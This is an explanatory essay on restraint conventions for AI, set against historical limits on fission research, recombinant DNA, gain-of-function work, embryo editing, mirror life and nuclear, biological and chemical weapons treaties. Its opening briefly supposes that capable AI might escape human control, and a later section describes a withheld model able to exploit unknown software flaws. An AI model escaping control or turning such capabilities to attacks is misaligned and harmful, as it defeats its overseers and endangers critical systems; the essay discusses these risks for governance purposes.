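# International Conventions to Restrain Dangerous AI Research and Misuse

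## What a restraint convention is

A restraint convention is a shared rule against doing certain research or using a technology in certain ways. It may be voluntary, as when scientists agree to stop a kind of experiment, or legally binding, as when states ratify a treaty against a class of weapons. Generative AI learns patterns from existing data and uses them to produce text, code, images or other output. It now includes agents, which use tools and act on a computer with little supervision. Some researchers and governments want restraint conventions for generative AI because a system that writes working software can also write malicious software, and because much more capable systems might escape human control. Others think such rules would fail or do more harm than good.

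### Joy's question

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in Wired, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy made a general case for "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was concerned with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including machines as intelligent as people, which he thought possible by 2030. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had come out of government laboratories and required mined and refined materials, while the newer technologies required mainly knowledge and companies were developing them for profit. Their products might also copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious person could do damage on the scale of a war. He rejected the alternatives because defensive shields would arrive too late or be as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against,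 and emigration into space would leave most people behind.

Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. It saw that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but little to copy, so its own research would end up arming terrorists and hostile states. Joy also conceded the main difficulty, which is that it is harder to check whether others have given something up the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. In 1945 the civilian and military sides of nuclear technology were reasonably separate and radioactivity was easy to measure, but neither advantage carries over to a technology built into commercial software.

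The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), arguing that these developments were inevitable and that the sensible response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Much of his argument depends on inevitability, because if someone will build the technology whatever anyone else decides, restraint only changes who builds it first. Matthijs Maas applied the dispute to AI in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), and separated whether restraint is desirable from whether it is viable. He was cautious about its desirability, since AI that stayed under human control could bring great wealth and help against other catastrophes, but he thought the usual pessimism about its viability was overdone.

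### Two targets

Joy wanted to stop certain research. A convention can also leave research alone and forbid harmful uses of AI that already exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects disaster from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, proposes both. MIRI's *Summary* of its November 2025 draft treaty includes a ban on training any AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number measures the size of a training run. As a first diplomatic step towards the treaty, MIRI suggests that the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

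These two rules would constrain different people. The limit on training applies to every developer, however good its intentions, but does nothing to stop a criminal who already has a model. The promise about cyberattacks lets developers build whatever they like and relies on the behaviour of everyone who has the resulting models. An outsider could also notice a breach of the training limit more easily, because a very large training run fills a data centre for weeks, while an attack may take one person and a rented server.

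AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so a ban on the harmful uses may also block the beneficial ones. A model that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or an attacker exploit them, and their requests may look the same. A limit on training blocks medical and scientific benefits along with the dangers unless it makes exceptions, while a limit on use requires enforcers to distinguish the engineer from the attacker.

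### How developers build and release a generative model

Three inputs drive progress in AI: computing power, algorithms and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) puts the cost of computation for one leading training run at roughly $500 million. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5x10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times MIRI's proposed limit. It also estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

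Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term refers to different models every year. A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies, and if it stays fixed, it will eventually cover more than the frontier. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025, according to MIRI, there were about 30.

Better algorithms are a second problem for thresholds. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in roughly two and a half to seven years, so a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^24. A lasting limit on capability therefore requires lowering the threshold repeatedly or also restricting research into algorithms, which is close to what Joy meant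 by limiting knowledge. Two recent techniques add to the difficulty. Reasoning models improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, which a cap on training FLOP does not count. In distillation, a developer cheaply obtains much of a stronger model's ability by training a small model on its outputs, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples.

The third input, data, consists of billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet. Developers can remove dangerous material before training begins, which is the earliest point where a rule could apply. The same report divides the whole process into six stages.

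| Stage | What the developer does | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and curation | Gathers and filters the training examples | Leave out instructions for making pathogens |
| Pre-training | Runs the examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Stay below a compute threshold |
| Post-training | Refines the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good outputs | Train the model to refuse certain requests |
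| System integration | Connects the model to an interface, filters and tools | Block dangerous requests and answers |
| Deployment and release | Opens the system to staff, customers or the public | Admit only users whose identity and purpose the company has checked |
| Monitoring and updates | Watches how people use the system and corrects faults | Report misuse and cut off the culprits |

How well the later rules work depends on how a model is released. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it. It can then refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the parameters, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Open-weight models have advantages, particularly for researchers and firms with little money.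 But rules for them have to take effect before release, because afterward the developer cannot recall the model, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is watching.

### Forms of restraint, from weakest to strongest

A single laboratory that holds back its own work is at the weak end of the range. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first.

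The decision bound only Anthropic, which could reverse it at will and without penalty. The company noted that even its own safety policy had not required the decision. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the model's safeguards pass risky questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic accepted that they would at first also divert some legitimate scientific and security work, an example of dual use. The earlier decision restrained release but not research, since Anthropic had already built the model it withheld, had used early versions internally since February, and was developing its successors.

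A moratorium among scientists is a temporary stop to a defined kind of work, lasting until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Molecular biologists called one on certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 they agreed on safety rules to replace it. A moratorium binds only those who consent to it. Someone who continues the work breaks no law but may lose the goodwill of colleagues, journals and funders, which can be enough to deter people in a small academic field. This threat is weaker for researchers whose employers do not need grants or publications.

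A professional code binds members of a profession indefinitely. Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt one resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to have the courage to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He saw this as part of verification, since the people inside a laboratory are the first to know what it is doing. A code's force depends on who can enforce it. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but AI researchers generally need no licence, so the worst they would face is dismissal or expulsion from a professional society.

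States start with a political declaration, a joint text that its signatories do not intend to be legally binding. According to *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, international lawyers generally agree that an agreement is legally binding only if the parties intend it to be. When Western delegations negotiated the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East-West commitments on security and human rights, they said explicitly that they did not intend it to be binding.

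Breaking a declaration still has consequences. The jurist Michel Virally described them in conclusions that the Institute of International Law printed with *International Texts of Legal Import in the Mutual Relations of their Authors* (1983) for information but did not adopt. In his view, an injured state may respond by any means that international law does not prohibit, and the offender cannot dismiss the complaint as interference in its internal affairs. A state may even acquire legal obligations if it appeared to make a legal commitment and another party relied on that appearance. Lawyers are still working out the details. In June 2026, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented five draft conclusions on the subject, which a drafting committee of the UN's International Law Commission had provisionally adopted.

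A treaty legally binds the states that join it, and a proven violation always gives other states the legal right to demand that the offender stop and repair the damage. It reaches companies and researchers only through the laws that each state passes at home. Virally observed that imprecise wording, reservations and discretionary conditions all weaken an obligation, so a vague treaty may restrain a government less than a precisely worded declaration would. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, so a state that suspects a violation must find most of the evidence itself.

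The strongest form is a treaty with inspection, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. MIRI's draft AI treaty, which borrows from it, would bind the United States and China first and other states as they joined. Any member could request an inspection at short notice, and a government under suspicion would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the treaty's council confirmed a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the offender to surrender AI hardware or call for sanctions. In an emergency, the draft would permit narrow cyber or military attacks on the facility. Inspections may reveal a breach before the forbidden model is finished, while the other parties still have time to respond.

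### What the evidence can show

Policymakers have to judge all this before they have all the facts. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

Case histories show that people have given up promising technologies, and sometimes why. But two biases make restraint look rarer than it was. Maas points out that dangerous weapons are famous while the ones nobody built get little mention, and that observers tend to explain a decision to stop by assuming the technology would never have worked. However, he also finds that AI lacks several features that aided restraint in the past, such as a long development path with no profitable products along the way. Statistics over many cases reduce the influence of any one famous example but rely on the same incomplete record.

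A draft treaty shows that a rule can be written down, but not that any government would sign it. Mathematical models of rivalry identify the conditions under which competitors would keep an agreement, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the United States and China meet them. Studies of verification can establish what inspectors could detect with given equipment if they were allowed in. Surveys record opinions that respondents can express without giving anything up. The most direct evidence available is how laboratories and governments have behaved so far, but it covers only a few years, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company held back a product on principle or to save money or win publicity.

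## When scientists limited their own research

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he realised that if a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, the process might become a self-sustaining chain reaction. Two years later he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which pieces the story together from letters, cables and interviews.

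In January 1939 Szilard heard in New York that researchers in Europe had split the uranium atom. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real. By mid-March experiments at Columbia showed that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction just possible. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the American journal *Physical Review* but asked it to delay publication. Fermi disliked this but went along with the majority.

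On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the main rival group. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals so that there was a record of who had been first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington doing related work agreed, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

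Joliot-Curie refused. The US government's history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributed this to a single letter that Americans had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. Weart found further reasons. The French team believed in open science. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and an American press release had wrongly implied that the Washington group had already announced the main result. Szilard's handling of the request hadn't helped. He had written to Paris in February to say that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks, and Fermi, writing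 two days after Szilard, did not mention secrecy.

The pact collapsed after about three weeks. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In early 1940 he withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists extra, because they would lose the chance to make a name by publishing. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him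 to agree. German physicists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

American physicists adopted a general rule for withholding fission research only in June 1940, after two physicists at Berkeley had published a step towards making plutonium without seeing its connection with fission. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send him papers on fission. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication, circulated the rest privately and promised their authors eventual publication with the original date. Within weeks it controlled everything American journals printed about fission, without government involvement. By then France was falling, and physicists who would have objected six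 months earlier felt they were practically at war.

The secrecy had a drawback that its organisers did not foresee. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched Western journals for reactions to his own work on fission and noticed that the well-known names in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Moscow also had spies, so it is hard to say how much the letter mattered. Breit's rule covered only publication, so the research continued, and several of the physicists who had argued for secrecy later helped build the bomb.

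### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but Berg put the work on hold after another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg did so because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned the precautions that microbiologists take.

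In 1973 other researchers described a much easier technique, which could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter calling for a moratorium on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or would insert DNA from animal viruses. Other recombinant work could continue.

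The moratorium lasted seven months. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written for MIRI, found that everyone observed it, although many disagreed with it and nobody enforced it. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon turned firmly against it.

About 140 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. They had little data, so they agreed to match containment to their best estimate of the risk, on a scale from minimal to high. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature required only minimal precautions. Work with animal viruses required moderate containment, meaning a more secure laboratory and a host organism that could barely grow outside it. They ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

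The biologist Sydney Brenner came up with the idea of the weakened host. By one account that Grace quotes, it won over many of the doubters because it let them do the experiments they wanted. Lawyers also had an effect. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained who might be liable if an engineered microbe hurt someone, and described the powers of federal workplace inspectors. This alarmed the scientists, and the next day they voted overwhelmingly for the recommendations. Watson and two other current or future Nobel laureates were among the few who voted no.

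In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. It relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 they imposed few constraints. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

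Asilomar is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because the danger turned out to be close to non-existent and biologists never had to abandon valuable work for good. Grace doubts that they would have, since many of them wanted above all to avoid outside regulation and get back to their experiments. Several participants noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed.

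Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that, a few weeks before the Asilomar meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If this had become public, the moratorium would have looked like a way of getting rich. The organisers had kept weapons off the agenda, but the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at the meeting were involved in it.

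### More transmissible viruses, 2012 to 2025

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose response to influenza resembles ours. H5N1 rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed cases. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They later extended it, then ended it in January 2013 for countries that had settled their safety rules. American biosecurity advisers had first wanted the journals to leave out the methods but changed their minds. Both papers appeared in full during the pause, so it did not keep others from learning how to make the altered viruses.

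The White House imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories. It suspended new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly, often called gain-of-function research, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. Virologists objected that the pause also covered routine work on vaccines and surveillance, and the NIH soon exempted several projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing risky proposals one at a time.

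President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order, which ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran and told agencies to suspend such work in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy to limit research done without federal money.

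### Heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2025

CRISPR is a cheap and precise way to cut DNA at a chosen place. If a doctor uses it on a patient's blood cells, the change ends with that patient, but changes to an egg, a sperm or an early embryo pass to later generations. In March 2015, a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, proposed a worldwide moratorium on such heritable changes, as Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* recounts. That December, an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, though laboratory work on embryos continued.

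He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, nevertheless announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Some foreign scientists had known of his plans and not made them public, which casts doubt on Joy's hope that people inside a field will report violations. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019. The same year, 18 scientists from seven countries argued that restraint should no longer be left to researchers and that each government should promise to forbid the practice for a fixed period.

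There is still no treaty on heritable editing. Cobb notes that it is illegal in most countries and that global summits, the latest in 2023, have opposed it. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium, but that same year a start-up named Preventive raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. Although most governments already agreed with the scientists, one determined person was enough to break the voluntary rule, and only a state could punish him.

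### Mirror life, from 2024

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and life on Earth uses almost only one form of each. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, and a living cell built entirely from them would be mirror life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape both the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check and the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought such a cell was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for one, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

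Some of the scientists gave up their own ambitions. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell before she joined the call. She later told NPR that scientists now had to discuss "safeguarding technologies that barely exist", according to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

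The proposal would not restrict individual mirror molecules, since they may make good drugs. Researchers spent much of 2025 discussing where to draw the line between making a molecule and making a cell. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also bring scientists much closer to making a mirror cell. At an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, according to Cobb, participants debated whether to ban such research or find a responsible way to do it, and who should decide. Some of them published a statement rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable. The restraint remains voluntary, and scientists have given up little so far because nobody is close to making a mirror cell.

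### Why some limits held

| Case | Size of field | Main funding | Commercial stakes | Physical containment | Safer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | A few laboratories | Universities and institutes | Hopes for nuclear power | No help, since the danger lay in the results | Share papers privately |
| Recombinant DNA | Small | Public | Just emerging | Secure laboratories | Weakened bacteria |
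| Transmissible viruses | Small and specialised | Public | Low | Secure laboratories, which can leak | Less dangerous strains, for some questions |
| Heritable editing | Large, with cheap tools | Public and private | Growing | No help to an edited child | Embryo screening, or editing a patient's own cells |
| Mirror life | Very small | Mostly public | Low for cells, higher for molecules | Doubtful after an escape | Mirror molecules alone |

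Scientists can restrain their research more easily in a small field, but small size isn't enough. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that very few people did recombinant DNA work in 1975, so they could keep it more or less under control, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. In early 1939, only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the decisive experiment on fission neutrons, yet one group's refusal was enough to ruin the plan to withhold results.

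Joliot-Curie could not comply without losing a lot. The biologists of 1975 could still do most of their experiments in weakened bacteria, and chemists who forgo mirror life can still make mirror molecules. Breit's scheme offered authors a recorded date and eventual credit. Szilard's had promised the same, but by the time of Breit's, American physicists had decided because of the war that withholding their results was worthwhile. He Jiankui had alternatives, because doctors can already protect a child from a father's HIV without gene editing, but they would not have made him the first to produce a gene-edited baby.

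The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the research. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised publicly funded scientists to agree on rules with the wider public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" (quoted in Grace). Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* (2023) applied his point to AI. Most biologists in the 1970s worked in public institutions, which made it easier for them to meet and speak freely, while most AI scientists work for private companies that compete and keep secrets. Rogers (2023), who covered the 1975 meeting as a journalist, wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that hundreds of AI companies would be harder to regulate than universities.

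Berg told Grace, however, that companies followed the NIH guidelines more closely than almost any university, although they were free to ignore them and critics expected them to. The companies had laboratories in towns whose residents could have picketed them, and they could afford secure buildings. They could also obey the guidelines and still sell insulin. A limit on how powerful a company's main product may become would be a much greater burden. Commercial interest also made new restrictions less likely. Congress considered a ban on recombinant DNA research after Asilomar, and Berg came to believe that it lost interest when Genentech, the first large biotechnology company, sold shares to the public.

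Containment applies only partly to AI. A model that stays on its developer's servers is a little like a microbe in a secure laboratory, but an open-weight model is like one that has escaped. AI also has no obvious counterpart to Brenner's weakened bacterium, which was designed not to survive outside the laboratory but was almost as good as the original for research. Weakening an AI model would usually reduce the capability that customers pay for.

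### The argument over Asilomar's legacy

People who propose rules for a new technology often invoke Asilomar, and AI researchers chose the same conference centre in 2017 to agree on a list of principles. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, distinguishes three versions of the original meeting that people have in mind. In the first, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In the second, they disrupted their own work for no good reason. In the third, an elite wrote lenient rules for itself to keep everyone else out.

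Berg argues that the public trusted the scientists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 because they had raised the alarm themselves, even though this held back their own work, and had let journalists watch them argue. Watson came to think the pause was unnecessary, and he was right that the hazard was small. But nobody could have shown that in 1974, and a seven-month delay to some experiments was a small sacrifice for the chance to learn more. The guidelines that followed held researchers back more, since the strictest rules lasted for years, although the better laboratory habits that came with them were useful anyway.

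Good evidence supports the third version. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes Baltimore telling an audience in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that the scientists had been making public policy in private. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar at Arizona State University, argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that this kind of self-regulation may win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy for a while, but eventually breeds distrust.

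*CRISPR Democracy*, which Hurlbut co-wrote, explains that the biologists at Asilomar treated the danger as an accidental escape from a laboratory, the part they understood best. They did not consider what would happen when companies released engineered crops on purpose, who would own the patents, or how farmers in poor countries would fare. All of these questions resurfaced later in lawsuits, boycotts, trade disputes and the destruction of test plots. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, makes a related complaint in an editorial described in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). She suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the concerns of people around the world seriously.

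The organisers certainly left these questions out. Showing that the omission caused the distrust is much harder, because the public had other reasons to dislike large seed companies and might have fought over their crops whatever the biologists had discussed in 1975. Berg defends the omission on the grounds that the planned experiments were much closer than such uses. But he concedes a good deal to his critics, since he thought the Asilomar model would fail in disputes over embryo research or modified crops, where money, religion and deeply held values divide people and more data will not lead them to agree.

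The 2025 anniversary meeting tried to correct the faults of the original. Campos and his colleagues brought together 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities, and made sure that a fifth were young researchers. Bossu (2025) points out in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* that this much wider group did not produce a joint statement. It instead published 27 separate "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only about 30 participants. According to Cobb, the meeting did not debate human genetic engineering or gain-of-function research, although the organisers had explicitly raised the latter.

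The 1975 meeting reached agreement in four days partly because its organisers invited people who mostly wanted the same thing and left the hardest questions off the agenda. AI developers could probably write a rule for themselves just as quickly, but they would face Kennedy's complaint, and it would be more justified because their employers stand to make far more money than Berg's university did. Rogers expected politicians, rather than researchers, to end up drafting the rules for AI.

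## When states banned weapons and technologies

Governments, unlike a meeting of scientists, can imprison people who break a rule and offer to give something up if rival countries do the same. They have used these powers to try to restrict atomic bombs, germs, poison gas, lasers and refrigerants, with widely varying results.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In March 1946, consultants to the US State Department, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed ending national control of atomic weapons. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a determined government, so an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the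 system collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed largely to please Congress, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Governments would be punished for holding a bomb, separating bomb material or running a dangerous project without a licence. This monopoly would have simplified inspection, because any dangerous plant run by a country would be an "unambiguous danger signal" and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose.

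Baruch worried about what arms controllers now call breakout, when a state leaves or breaks an agreement and gains the forbidden capability before others can respond. He estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the long public argument over the veto was a distraction, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which a veto could not prevent.

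The more serious disagreement was about who should go first. Baruch wanted an early survey of every country's uranium, while the United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system was working. Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries outlaw atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and only afterwards consider how to check on each other. That would have disarmed the United States before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union.

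At the end of December, the UN's atomic commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune called this "a historic agreement on major principles" in a report that appears in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan had failed by early 1947.

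Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents showing that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council in November 1946, so he did not reject all inspection. However, he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years and saw it as diplomatic leverage. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

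Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the failure. One was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin considered vital to his country's survival. Any agreement between rivals would face a similar problem.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, avoided this problem by leaving out inspection. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three formal custodians. Around the time the treaty came into force in 1975, Soviet officials were building up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people on weapons work.

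In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for about fourteen years. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

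Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. The first objection has some force because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory may use the same fermenters. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, as Russia did in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, but the council rejected the investigation Russia proposed. No government now admits to having biological weapons, though the United States believes that Russia and North Korea still have programmes.

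### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has far more extensive procedures for checking compliance. It forbids members to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Each member must declare its weapons and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely visit the plants. They also watched the destruction of all the chemical agents that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

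Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty. Russia declared its stockpile destroyed in 2017, and the next year, according to the British government, its agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England.

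The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory. The accused government may get only twelve hours' notice and has no right to refuse, but as a compromise it may hide unrelated equipment to protect military and commercial secrets. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, might turn out to be wrong, and might face a demand in return. After the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help in identifying the poison but did not request a challenge inspection of Russia's laboratories. MIRI's draft AI treaty also relies on inspections at short notice, and governments might be just as reluctant to request them.

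### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose because many of the chemicals used in them also have peaceful uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but German troops released it against French lines in 1915. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint pen ink and mustard gas. Under the convention's general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds it in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule for germs and toxins.

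This suits dual-use technology because legitimate users can carry on and the rule does not go out of date. At the time of the Salisbury attack, the treaty's lists of chemicals did not include Novichok agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, but using one to poison people was already illegal. Members added them to the lists in 2019. Biologists can now order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which the negotiators of 1972 did not foresee. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal article of April 2026, argues that the biological convention already provides a basis for requiring suppliers to screen these orders, so governments need only clarify it, though even that would be hard to agree on.

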